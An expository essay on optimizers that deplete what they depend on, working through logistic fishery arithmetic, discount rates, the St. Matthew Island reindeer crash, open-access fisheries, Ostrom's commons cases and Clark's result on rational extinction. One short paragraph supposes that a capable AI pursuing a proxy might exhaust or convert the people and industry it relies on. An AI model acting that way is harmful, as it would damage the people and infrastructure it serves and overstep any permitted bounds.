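# Optimizers That Exhaust What They Depend On

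## What it takes for an optimizer to preserve its support

An optimizer is any process that pushes some quantity up, such as a firm raising its profits or natural selection raising the share of whichever genes leave the most copies. Nearly every optimizer depends on something it can damage, as a herd depends on pasture, a parasite on a living host, and a fishing fleet on fish. Here, "support" means whatever an optimizer needs to keep working (many authors say "substrate"). Some optimizers leave their support in good condition, while others exhaust it.

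On a dairy farm where the owner pays the manager by the litre of milk, the manager is the optimizer, and the cows and grass are the support. Litres are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner actually wants, which is a farm that makes money year after year. The manager can raise this year's litres by putting more cows on the field than the grass can feed, and for a season or two both the litres and the owner's income will rise. Then the grass thins, but the manager's pay does not reflect this until the milk falls too. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives a general reason for this gap. People have to settle on a proxy in limited time, so it cannot contain information about longer-term outcomes. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information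 does not exist yet. For the same reason, the monthly litres cannot include the state of the pasture ten years from now.

Unlike the farm manager, who can picture next summer's grass and sell some cows today, natural selection has no foresight. It favors whichever variant reproduces better at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolving to Extinction* illustrates this with a thought experiment about a sexually reproducing species in which a perfect DNA-copying mechanism appears. Most mutations are harmful, so carriers do better than the rest, and they still pick up the occasional useful mutation by mating with non-carriers. The mechanism therefore spreads to the whole species, which then stops producing new variation and dies out in an ice age ten thousand years later.

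Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction. A selection process tries many options, scores them and keeps the best. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one run, and each choice changes what it can do next. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between blind and planned optimization, since a chess program searches through thousands of moves to play one game well. Still, it helps explain why selection fails when trials wear out the support. Selection relies on each trial leaving the other options as good as they were.

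Skill at reaching a target also does little to protect an optimizer's support, because an optimizer can correct nearly every departure from its target and still be unable to repair what it runs on. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Flint's example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks out a few walls at night, the team rebuilds them in the morning. But if a disturbance is violent enough to leave no builders, the house doesn't get built. Similarly, a robot that moves a vase may cope with many changes to the room and the vase but stop working after slight damage to itself.

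### How a stock renews itself

Many supports grow back, and the standard simple model of how they do so is the logistic one. Let x be the size of the stock, say tonnes of fish. Let K be the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the surroundings can hold, and let r be the renewal rate, the rate of growth when the stock is small. Then

growth per year = r·x·(1 − x/K)

Growth is low when there are few fish to breed, and also near K, where crowding and hunger limit it. The same expression equals rK/4 − (r/K)·(x − K/2)². The squared term can only subtract, so growth is greatest when that term is zero, at x = K/2, where growth equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that the stock can replace indefinitely.

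*Fishery Management*, an online lecture from the open-source economics project QuantEcon, uses an intrinsic growth rate of r = 0.5 and a carrying capacity of K = 1,000 tonnes. Growth then peaks at 125 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. Suppose a fleet starts with that stock and takes 130 tonnes every year, 4% more than peak growth.

| Year | Catch (tonnes) | Growth that year | Stock left at year's end |
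|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 125 | 495 |
| 10 | 130 | 124 | 446 |
| 20 | 130 | 116 | 353 |
| 25 | 130 | 99 | 242 |
| 28 | 130 | 65 | 90 |
| 29 | 130 | 41 | 1 |

After a decade the stock is down by about a tenth, which would probably be within the survey's error in a real sea. But below K/2 every lost tonne also lowers the next year's growth, so the shortfall grows each year, and the last 353 tonnes are gone in nine years. The catch is 130 tonnes in all 29 years, so anyone who watches only the catch gets no warning. Real fisheries do sometimes end this way. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* cites an analysis by Mullon and colleagues of 1,519 catch records, 366 of which ended in collapse. One of the three patterns they found was a sudden drop to zero after years of apparently stable landings.

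### How much a later loss counts

Whether 130 tonnes is a bad plan depends partly on how much weight the fleet gives to year 30. Economists express this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's weight falls with each year of waiting. The discount factor is the weight that remains. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which tells British officials how to appraise public projects, sets the rate at 3.5% a year after inflation. At that rate, £100 in thirty years counts for about £36 today, a discount factor of 0.36. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), only half a percentage point of that rate reflects pure time preference, or impatience, while two points come from the expectation that people will be richer later and will need the money less.

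(The vocabulary is a trap for readers of machine learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, call the factor itself the "discount rate". An agent whose factor is zero cares only about the immediate reward. Here a high rate always means impatience, and a high factor means patience.)

In the fishery, the better plan depends on the discount rate. The fleet can take 130 tonnes a year for 29 years and then nothing, or 125 tonnes a year forever. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the extra 5 tonnes a year are worth about 90 tonnes of fish today, while the lost catches from year 30 onwards are worth about 1,317, so preservation is much better. The two plans break even at a rate of about 12%, and a fleet that discounts future catches at a higher rate does better by exhausting the fishery.

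### Four conditions that favour preservation

An optimizer is likelier to preserve its support when

- its choices respond to the damage;
- later losses weigh enough against present gains;
- enough of the loss falls on the optimizer itself;
- it expects no substitute before the support fails.

The following sections test each case against these four conditions. They matter only once the optimizer is strong enough to do serious damage. For example, a fleet that can catch at most 60 tonnes a year from a healthy stock of this kind will not exhaust it, however careless the crews are.

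An optimizer's response to a decline in its support has to be large enough and come in time. QuantEcon compares two harvest rules in a version of the fishery where growth varies randomly from year to year. One rule takes a fixed 125 tonnes. The other keeps fishing effort constant, which takes a quarter of the stock each year, so the catch shrinks when the stock does. When growth is steady, the two rules produce the same yield. Over 100 simulated years with moderate random variation, 68.5% of the fixed-quota fisheries collapsed, and essentially none of the constant-effort fisheries did. Managers of real fisheries can also cut catches in response to a decline, even if they do so late. Crews overfished lingcod off the US Pacific coast for nearly three decades, and by 1993 the stock was at 27% of the level that supports the maximum yield. A rebuilding plan cut catches sharply after 1999, and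 by 2004 the stock was back above the maximum-yield level, helped by an unusually good year for young fish.

A planner with full control and the right incentives can still manage a resource badly. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes gave 48 people sole control of reindeer quotas, each in a simulated district of northern Norway where earlier herds had stripped the lichen. They had no competitors, and although they managed the herd for only twelve years, they were told to maximize income over an infinite horizon, so they had no reason to sell it off at the end. On average they earned 29% of what the best policy would have, and half of them earned less than 10%. Those who had exact figures on how fast lichen regrows did better, but still averaged only 43%. The better performers mostly cut quotas when they saw lichen declining, about a year and a half late, and did not work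 out how small a herd would let it recover.

This was a hard test because it began in a crisis. Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* used a gentler one, giving each of 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, exclusive rights to an untouched simulated fish stock. They built 60% too much fishing capacity, yet the stock ended only 15% below its best level. Misjudgement alone was expensive there but not ruinous. Moxnes (2012), in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, compares this kind of error to filling a glass through a funnel. A person who shuts the tap only when the glass is full spills water, because the funnel still holds some, just as a fishery still has the boats its owners have already built.

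Patience about later losses protects the support only if the patient party also bears them. Suppose fifteen boats share the fishery equally and one takes the extra 5 tonnes a year while the others carry on as before. At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, that boat keeps the whole gain of 90 tonnes, and its fifteenth of the loss is about 88 tonnes. It gains slightly by wrecking the fishery, whereas a sole owner using the same rate would lose far more than it gained. The incentive is worse still under open access, where anyone may fish and nobody controls the total, because nobody owns the stock and so nobody gains by protecting it. Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, sets out the economist H. S. Gordon's 1954 theory that fishing continues until the stock is so thin that the catch only just covers the cost of the effort. A higher price for fish therefore leaves fewer fish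 in the sea.

An optimizer that meets the other three conditions may still exhaust its support if it expects a substitute. If the fleet is confident that fish farms will supply 125 tonnes a year at the same cost from year 30, the loss of 1,317 tonnes drops out of its calculation and the 130-tonne plan becomes the better one. The decision depends on the fleet's expectation, which may be wrong. If the farms arrive ten years late, the fleet will have nothing to catch while it waits.

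These conditions have to be restated for natural selection, because selection doesn't weigh or expect anything. A future loss affects the outcome only to the extent that it already makes one variant leave fewer copies than other variants. A loss that will affect all variants equally, like the ice age in Yudkowsky's example, doesn't change which of them spreads. For a parasite, a substitute is another host within reach.

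### Exhaustion by mistake and conversion on purpose

An optimizer can deliberately give up its support for something it values more. A farm owner who sells the pasture to a housing developer and lives comfortably on the proceeds has ended the farm as thoroughly as overgrazing would, but has not failed. The same can hold for a living stock. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) derives conditions under which even a sole owner gains most by harvesting to extinction, for instance when the stock starts out small and the discount rate exceeds the species' capacity to grow. Such deliberate conversion differs from mistaken exhaustion, which defeats the optimizer's own aim. Moxnes's reindeer managers, for example, wanted a lasting income and destroyed its source.

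A fair way to tell them apart is to ask whether the optimizer would do the same again if it had known what would follow. The owner who sold would, but the reindeer managers would not. The test is harder to apply to the fifteen-boat fishery, where each crew may judge its own interest correctly while the fleet gets a result that none of them wants. The answer there depends on whether one asks about a boat or the fleet. Another hard case is a farm manager who collects two years of litre bonuses and then moves to another job, because the manager has made no mistake even though the owner has lost a farm. An optimizer that pursues a proxy may defeat its designer's purpose without lowering its own score.

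AI systems that pursue proxies also have a support, which at present includes people, power stations and chip factories. A capable system might maintain that support, or it might exhaust or convert it. The usual starting point is that continued operation and resources could become useful to a system as means to its goal, though *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says this depends on the system and its constraints. How far this would lead a system to protect the people and industry it relies on is disputed.

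## Overgrazing without foresight: the reindeer of St. Matthew Island

St. Matthew Island is an uninhabited strip of tundra in the Bering Sea, about 32 miles long and four miles wide. Its only native land mammals are a vole and the arctic fox. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard landed 29 reindeer there as an emergency food supply for the crew of a wartime radio navigation station. The crew left before shooting any of them, according to the Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*. The herd then had no wolves and almost no people hunting it, and it had no way off the island.

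What happened next is known mainly from three visits by David Klein, an Alaskan wildlife biologist.

| Summer | Reindeer | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 24 females and 5 males released |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 1,226 counted on foot, plus about 10% for animals missed in fog |
| 1963 | 6,000 | one-day estimate from two helicopters |
| 1966 | 42 | counted on foot, then checked from the air |

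The 1963 figure is the roughest, though an error of a thousand either way would hardly change the overall pattern. In an interview published by the University of Alaska Fairbanks (2018), Klein recalled that fog had spoiled every count from the ground until the day a ship came to collect the party. The captain lent two helicopters, and two observers each counted half the island, estimating the size of large groups by eye.

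Nobody saw the crash. Observers on a Navy plane that crossed the island in May 1964 saw no reindeer, and Klein's team assumed that the plane had flown too fast and too high to spot them. In August 1965, Coast Guard men went ashore to hunt and found about 40 animals among bleached skeletons. Only one of the 42 survivors in 1966 was a known male, and he was probably infertile. USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer* gives 1981 as the year the last reindeer died, while Klein gives 1982.

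### A herd living on old growth

In summer the reindeer ate mostly sedges, grasses and willow leaves, which grow back every year. In winter they relied on lichens, slow-growing partnerships of fungi and algae that form a mat on the ground. The reindeer could reach the lichens only on flats and ridges where the wind kept the snow thin. No large animal had grazed the mat before 1944, and it was 8–12 cm deep in places.

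Klein, in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, attributes the boom to this untouched mat of lichen. It had built up over many years, and a year's growth could replace only a fraction of what a large herd ate. While such a store lasts, the size of the herd need not depend on how fast lichen grows.

The reindeer also destroyed much more lichen than they ate. The base of an old lichen is dead, and Klein said in the interview that when a reindeer pulled on the lichen, the living top came away with the base, so little remained to regrow. Hooves shattered the dry mat, and the wind blew many of the fragments out to sea.

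The animals showed no sign of this at first. Klein and Whisenhant (1958), in *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*, reported that the twelve reindeer they shot in the summer of 1957 were all in excellent condition, and that two large bulls had three to four inches of fat on their rumps. Yet the lichen mat on the main wintering grounds was seldom more than an inch deep and lay in loose pieces. Fat in July reflects the summer's sedges, so it was a poor guide to the winter range. Births also depended on how well the cows were eating at the time, not on how much lichen would be left for their fawns. Sedges and willows spread where the lichen had gone, which gave the herd some replacement food and probably hid the shortage for longer.

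This delay did more harm because the herd was growing so fast. If the herd grew steadily between the counts, it spent about 3,800 reindeer-winters on the island in its first 13 winters and about 16,500 in the next six. The winter of 1963–64 would have added 6,000 more, well over the total for the first 13. Klein cites an old guideline of at most 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, or roughly 2,000 to 2,300 for the whole island, though perhaps half the island is bare rock. The herd passed that range by about 1959 and kept growing for another four years.

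### The herd and the range in 1963

*Note to File* (Lee, 2023) reprints the 1968 paper in which Klein set out his main evidence. Between 1957 and 1963, the average weight of adult females fell by 38% and that of adult males by 43%. The 1957 animals were unusually heavy, and the 1963 weights were about normal for domestic herds, so the decline doesn't by itself show starvation. The samples were also small, with 12 animals in 1957 and 15 in 1963.

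The evidence on lichen is stronger. In eight small plots that Klein mapped in both years, lichen cover fell from 74% of the ground to 13%, and most of the lichen there in 1957 was already shattered. Klein also compared St. Matthew with Hall Island, a few miles to the north, which the reindeer never reached. In 1985, two decades after the crash, he found 35 grams of dry lichen per square metre on St. Matthew, about 6% of the 550 grams on Hall. By 2005 that share had risen to 12%, according to *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009).

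A doubling in 20 years is growth of about 3.5% a year, while the herd had been growing at 28%. In the logistic model, a stock with a renewal rate of 3.5% can replace at most about 0.9% of its full size each year. This is only a rough guide to the original mat, because the lichens that grew back were different species that reindeer like less. Klein and Shulski also found that a warmer, drier climate with less fog had made conditions worse for lichen. Lichen has also been slow to recover elsewhere. On Hagemeister Island, also in Alaska, people removed the reindeer in 1993 after overgrazing, and *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* estimates that it will take 34 to 41 years for there to be enough lichen to graze.

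### Overgrazing or weather

Everyone agrees that the reindeer starved. Klein examined the skeletons in 1966 and found every marrow cavity in the long bones empty. Marrow fat can last five years or more after death, so these animals had used theirs up before they died. He estimated from fetus size that four of the females had died in late February and March. Researchers disagree about why the herd could not get food.

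Klein's 1968 paper attributes the crash to the combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals competing for what was left, the animals' poor condition after a crowded summer, and extreme snow. Miller, Barry and Calvert argue in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005) that the snow alone was enough to cause it.

Klein had reported that fawns per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which suggested that the herd was in trouble. Miller and colleagues found that he had mistakenly taken the 75 from a small sample he had earlier set aside as biased. The better figure for 1957 is about 60, so there was no decline. Klein also reported that yearlings fell from 45 to 26 per 100 cows, but the estimate from the skeletons was about 65 for 1963, and Miller and colleagues trust neither 1963 figure. The herd's growth did not clearly slow either. If the herd grew as fast as biologically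 possible for its first two years, constant growth of 28% a year would then bring it to 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963.

They also argue that hunger from overgrazing reduces a herd more slowly than this. On St. Paul Island, to the south-east, an earlier herd took 12 years to dwindle almost to nothing. A bad winter can kill most of a herd even when it has plenty of room. Caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic declined by 83% in the winter of 1996–97, from a density of 0.03 animals per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St. Matthew. Popular Science's *How a rainstorm killed 61,000 reindeer* describes a similar case from 2013, when 61,000 reindeer starved on a Siberian peninsula because autumn rain had frozen over their food.

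These cases show that weather can kill most of a herd whatever the state of its pasture. The reanalysis also makes it likely that the St. Matthew reindeer were still breeding well in 1963. But neither point shows that the herd would have died on an ungrazed range, though Miller and colleagues believe it would have. Klein thought that the winters during the herd's rapid growth had been favourable, and good breeding after easy winters is little evidence of how well the herd could withstand a hard one.

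Some invented numbers show how hunger and weather can combine. Suppose a herd needs 100 tonnes of forage to get through the winter.

- On an ungrazed range with 1,000 tonnes, deep snow that covers 80% of the food leaves 200 tonnes within reach, and the herd survives.
- On a depleted range with 300 tonnes, an ordinary winter that covers half leaves 150. The herd survives and breeds, and nothing seems wrong.
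- On the same depleted range, the deep snow leaves 60 tonnes, and most of the herd starves.
- If ice seals off 99% of the food, the herd starves on either range.

Klein's account fits the third case, and Miller and colleagues' account fits the fourth. Choosing between them requires knowing how much forage the snow and ice put out of reach on St. Matthew that winter, which nobody measured. The nearest weather stations, on St. Paul and Nunivak islands, were about 250 miles away. Both had record snow for the time of year, and Nunivak had 48 inches on the ground in April.

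Klein later worked with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh, to reconstruct that winter. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that they found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964, a week of wind chill below −40°, and hard crusts on deep snow. They concluded that the reindeer could reach practically none of their "already depleted" food. Klein had come to give the weather a larger role, while still holding that overgrazing contributed. Miller and colleagues suspect there was also ice, but accept that no one will ever know.

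The neighbouring herds may provide the most useful evidence. Klein reported that St. Paul's new herd came through the same winter well, while Nunivak's lost a considerable number but had no large die-off. Nunivak usually has harsher winters than St. Matthew, which counts against regional snow alone as the cause. St. Paul is a weaker comparison because it lies farther south, and its herd was much less dense and had already lost about 40% of its animals the winter before. A local ice storm could also have struck St. Matthew and missed the other two islands. Most likely, the weather determined when the herd collapsed and made the collapse sudden, while overgrazing had greatly reduced the chance that part of the herd would survive. Even Miller and colleagues expected a food-driven decline eventually, though a slower and perhaps smaller one.

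### Why one island is not a law

Biologists often cite St. Matthew as an example of a population that outgrows its food and crashes, but the record consists of one release, three later counts and one crash that nobody observed. There was no comparison island where someone kept the herd at 1,000 animals through the same winter. The fenced plots that Klein built in 1957 to keep reindeer out were a weak control because the lichen inside was already badly damaged, the wire rusted in the sea air, and bulls rubbing their antlers on one fence got stuck and knocked it down.

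St. Matthew is famous partly because its herd crashed so spectacularly, and reindeer on other islands have had different histories. *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change* (Klein and Shulski, 2011) describes two herds that began in 1911. On St. Paul, 25 animals became more than 2,000 by 1938, then fell to two by 1951. On St. George, 40 miles away, 15 animals became 222 in eleven years, then the herd shrank and stayed at 40 to 60 for a long time, perhaps partly because villagers there could hunt the reindeer more easily. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, the reindeer had apparently settled at about 4,000, according to Klein's 1968 paper.

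Food explains some of these differences. Klein and Shulski note that on some islands outside the Arctic, reindeer stripped the lichen and then lived through the winter on grasses that withstand grazing. On Svalbard, by contrast, reindeer that regained access to lichen-rich ground after nearly a century multiplied quickly and used up the lichen. The cases support the fairly narrow claim that reindeer confined to a small northern island without predators will probably strip its slow-growing lichen if nobody controls their numbers. Whether the herd then crashes, dwindles or switches to grass depends on its other food, the winters and the amount of hunting.

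### The four conditions on St. Matthew

The herd responded to the damage, but too weakly to stop growing. The animals got smaller, and perhaps fewer of the young survived, but in 1963 the herd was still growing by about 17% a year on Klein's estimate and 28% on Miller and colleagues'. Nobody was setting a quota on St. Matthew, whereas the human managers in Moxnes's simulation did cut their quotas when lichen declined, though late.

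Reindeer do not plan for the winter after next, so future losses did not affect how much they ate. Those losses fell almost entirely on the herd itself, but that did not prevent the overgrazing. An animal that ate less would have left more lichen for its neighbours, as on a pasture that several herders share, and would probably have raised fewer fawns. Natural selection therefore had no obvious way to favour restraint, and 19 years is only a few reindeer generations.

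Without the lichen, the island also had no food that could sustain 6,000 reindeer through such a winter. Mainland caribou can move to fresh ground when they have worn out a range, and Klein thought this normally keeps them from destroying their food. The island reindeer had the same appetite but could not move to a new range.

In 1958 Klein and Whisenhant foresaw the danger. They wrote of an "expected crash decline" and thought it desirable to remove the whole herd. But fog and distance made that impractical, and there was no market for the meat, so they recommended leaving the reindeer alone as an experiment in population dynamics.

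## Fisheries and whaling: when exhausting the stock is the rational choice

Unlike the reindeer on St. Matthew, people who hunt fish and whales usually have some idea of what they are doing to the stock, and they have ruined many stocks anyway. Economists have two explanations that do not rely on ignorance. One is that many fishers compete for fish that none of them owns. The other is that even a sole owner may sell off the stock because the money will grow faster elsewhere than the stock would.

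### Open access

In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), he found more fishermen and many more traps than before, but landings had not risen in years. The fishermen were poor, and there were too many of them. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributed this to the sea's resources yielding no rent, meaning income beyond the cost of keeping boats and crews at work.

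The fishery from the first section, with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, shows how the rent disappears. Suppose each boat catches 1% of the stock each year and costs as much to run each year, wages included, as 4 tonnes of fish sell for. With E boats, the stock settles at 1,000 − 20E tonnes, where the catch equals growth.

| Outcome | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch | Yearly cost | Yearly profit |
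|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profit | 15 | 700 | 105 | 60 | 45 |
| Largest catch | 25 | 500 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| Open access | 30 | 400 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

A sole owner would stop at 15 boats. Under open access, a sixteenth joins because it will catch 6.8 tonnes of fish and its costs equal the value of only 4. It gains 2.8 tonnes, but it reduces the catch of each of the other 15 boats from 7 tonnes to 6.8, a combined loss of 3 tonnes. Neither this newcomer nor the next has any reason to count the loss to others, so boats keep joining until each catches only the 4 tonnes needed to cover its costs. If the price of fish then doubles, 2 tonnes will cover a boat's costs, the fleet will grow to 40, and the stock will fall to 200 tonnes. In this model, open access eliminates all the profit and much of the stock, but the cost of fishing keeps more boats from joining before the fish run out.

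The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the same reasoning famous in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin, who was mainly interested in human population growth, imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder keeps adding cows, because the others bear most of the damage, until the pasture fails. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that William Lloyd had made this argument in lectures in the 1830s, and that Gordon's version also preceded Hardin's. According to *The "Commons" Discourse on Marine Fisheries Resources*, some laws and treaties already limited entry to fisheries by the late 1960s.

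The essay also blurred the distinction between a pasture that anyone may enter and one that belongs to a village, which can keep strangers out and make rules for its members. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that economists had misunderstood common property, which had served people well since prehistory.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected much of the evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They agreed to draw lots for the sites each September and then move along by one site every day, so that everyone gets a turn at the good ones. A boat that takes a site out of turn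 will meet the boat whose turn it is, so the fishers need little other policing.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and the users had a say in changing them. The monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, disputes were easy to settle, and the government let the users organize themselves. Rules like these shift the loss onto the person who causes it, which open access does not do.

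Ostrom picked many of these cases because they had lasted so long. They show that people can share a resource for centuries, but not how often they succeed. She also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. The groups were fairly small, from 50 to 15,000 people within one country. Whalers from several nations on the open ocean would find it much harder to exclude newcomers or watch one another.

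### An owner who sells the stock

The obvious cure suggested by Gordon's argument is to give the stock a single owner, but Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed in 1973 that a sole owner might rationally drive the stock to extinction. His result contradicted a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner, who concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate (Munro and Sumaila, 2015, *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*).

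The argument is simplest when catching the animals costs next to nothing. The owner can treat the stock as money in an account. One more whale left in the sea adds G′(x) whales to each year's growth, where G(x) is the growth of a stock of size x and G′(x) is its slope. If the owner sells that whale and invests the proceeds, they earn interest at the rate δ, which is also the owner's discount rate. While G′(x) is greater than δ, the whale is worth more alive. When it is smaller, the owner should sell. The best stock is therefore the one at which

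G′(x) = δ

For logistic growth, G′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), so the best stock is

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

An owner with a discount rate (δ) of zero keeps the stock at K/2, which gives the largest sustainable catch. As δ rises, the most profitable stock shrinks, and it falls to zero once δ reaches r, the growth rate of a very small population. Whales breed fastest when there are few of them, so at that point a stock of any size grows no faster than the money from selling it would.

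Fast-growing fish are fairly safe from this. In the fishery with r = 0.5, an owner using the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate would keep a stock of 465 tonnes and catch 124 tonnes a year, almost the maximum. At a rate of about 12%, where the first section's two plans are worth the same, the owner would do better than under either plan by fishing the stock down to 380 tonnes and then catching 118 tonnes a year.

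Whales breed much more slowly. Suppose an owner starts with 75,000 whales of a species with r = 5% and K = 150,000. The table gives the owner's yearly income under three plans, in units of the value of one whale.

| Whales kept | Whales sold now | Yearly catch | Income at δ = 3.5% | Income at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0 | 1,875 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| 22,500 | 52,500 | 956 | 2,794 | 6,206 |
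| 0 | 75,000 | 0 | 2,625 | 7,500 |

At a 10% return, an owner who kills every whale and invests the money permanently earns four times as much as one who takes the largest sustainable catch. At 3.5%, it is most profitable to keep some whales, but only 15% of the number the sea could support.

The table is based on a constant price, but selling 75,000 whales at once would lower it. An owner would probably spread the killing over several years, which would only slow the sale and would still be a deliberate case of what the first section calls conversion.

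Exhausting the stock may still be bad for everyone else. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons why a government might keep whales that a private owner would sell. Society's discount rate is probably lower than a private investor's, and many people value the existence of whales, but that value brings the owner no income.

### How costs protect a stock

The formula leaves out the cost of hunting. Gordon's boats stopped at 400 tonnes because thin stocks are expensive to fish, and the same expense limits a sole owner. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) made this point against economist Vernon Smith's model, in which slow-growing species were headed for extinction. When fish are scattered over the ocean, each fisher's catch falls towards zero as the stock does, so the cost of catching the next fish rises without limit. Eventually it exceeds the price, and even an owner who cares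 nothing about the future will stop.

In the 30-boat fishery that point is 400 tonnes, the same level that open access reached. As Munro and Sumaila recount, Anthony Scott observed in 1955 that a sole owner who cares only about the current season will fish the stock down to the open-access level.

Costs give a more patient owner a second reason to keep fish, because a dense stock makes the whole catch cheaper. The rule that Munro and Sumaila set out adds this saving to G′(x) before comparing the total with δ. With the boat costs above, the best stock at a discount rate of 3.5% is about 685 tonnes instead of 465, and the owner would have to discount the future at 100% a year before it fell to 500.

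Real fisheries may often be like this. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, estimated the most profitable stock size for four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a long-lived, slow-growing fish. In all four, that stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), they concluded that fishers need secure harvesting rights, held individually or by a community, so that the people who cut their catch now will benefit when the stock recovers.

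Clark and his colleagues replied in 2010, and the argument depended on how the catch varies with fishing effort and the size of the stock. Suppose the catch is proportional to (effort)^a × (stock)^b. If a + b is greater than 1, the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock vanishes, and extinction is never the best plan at any discount rate. If a + b is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rate makes extinction the best plan. Grafton and colleagues' estimate for one of their fisheries was exactly 1. Their results are therefore good evidence that costs protect many stocks at ordinary prices and discount rates, but they do not show that costs always will.

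Schooling fish are the clearest exception to the rule that catching costs rise as a stock shrinks. Sinn mentions the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in such dense shoals that catches may stay high down to the last shoal. Clark gave a stricter condition for stocks where costs do rise but even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch. Extinction is then certain to be the most profitable plan if the discount rate, δ, is more than twice the stock's maximum growth rate, r. An animal left alive earns a return by breeding and by making the others cheaper to catch, and each of these adds at most r. The 10% in the whale example is right at the 2r limit.

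### Starting from a small stock

The size of the stock when the owner takes over can matter more than the discount rate. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Cropper proved that if the stock starts close enough to that level, and the owner can still profitably catch animals below it, driving the species extinct is the owner's best plan at any positive discount rate.

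Exhausting a depleted stock can be the rational choice because recovery takes so long. Suppose a whale population needs at least 1,000 animals to survive and has 1,010, and that the surplus of 10 grows by 2% a year. The surplus will double about every 35 years, and the population will take about 245 years to reach 2,280. At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, £1 million that far in the future is worth about £220 today, so the owner does better to sell all 1,010 whales now. Cropper notes that open access may have depleted the stock in the first place, so transferring it to a private owner at that stage could lead to its extinction.

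Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that a large enough starting stock may be worth keeping even when the interest rate exceeds the rate at which the species can grow. This can happen when the benefit from fishing does not rise in proportion to the catch, for example because large catches push down the price.

Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, analyze a case where costs fall as the stock grows. An extra tonne left in the water adds at most 0.37 tonnes to growth. At a discount rate of 10%, the owner should let the stock recover from any starting size. At 45%, well above the maximum 37% return from growth, the owner should still preserve a large stock but fish out a small one. At 47%, the owner should also fish out a very large stock, because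 taking everything at once is more profitable, and preserve only a medium-sized one. Comparing the discount rate δ with the growth rate r is therefore a useful first check, but it does not determine what an owner should do.

### Two fleets that know everything

A stock shared by a few countries falls between one with a sole owner and one open to everyone. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries that each know how the fish grow and take account of the other's catch. If the countries leave an amount s in the water, the stock next year is s^α. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, so losing half the catch hurts equally whether the catch was large or small, and a catch of zero is infinitely bad.

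Let α = 0.5 and the discount factor be 0.95. An unfished stock then settles at 1. If a fleet leaves 1% more fish, next year's stock is 0.5% larger, the following year's 0.25% larger, and so on. Weighted by the discount factor, these gains add up to about 0.905%. The fleet does best when the catch it gives up today is worth as much as those later gains, which happens when it catches 1.105 tonnes for every tonne left in the water.

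A joint manager catches 1.105 tonnes of fish for every tonne left. When fleets fish separately, each one catches that much for every tonne left, so the total catch per tonne left is 2.21 tonnes with two fleets and 4.42 tonnes with four.

| Management | Steady stock | Total yearly catch | Catch per fleet | Catch per fleet if they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.475 | 0.249 | – | – |
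| Two fleets | 0.311 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Four fleets | 0.184 | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.062 |

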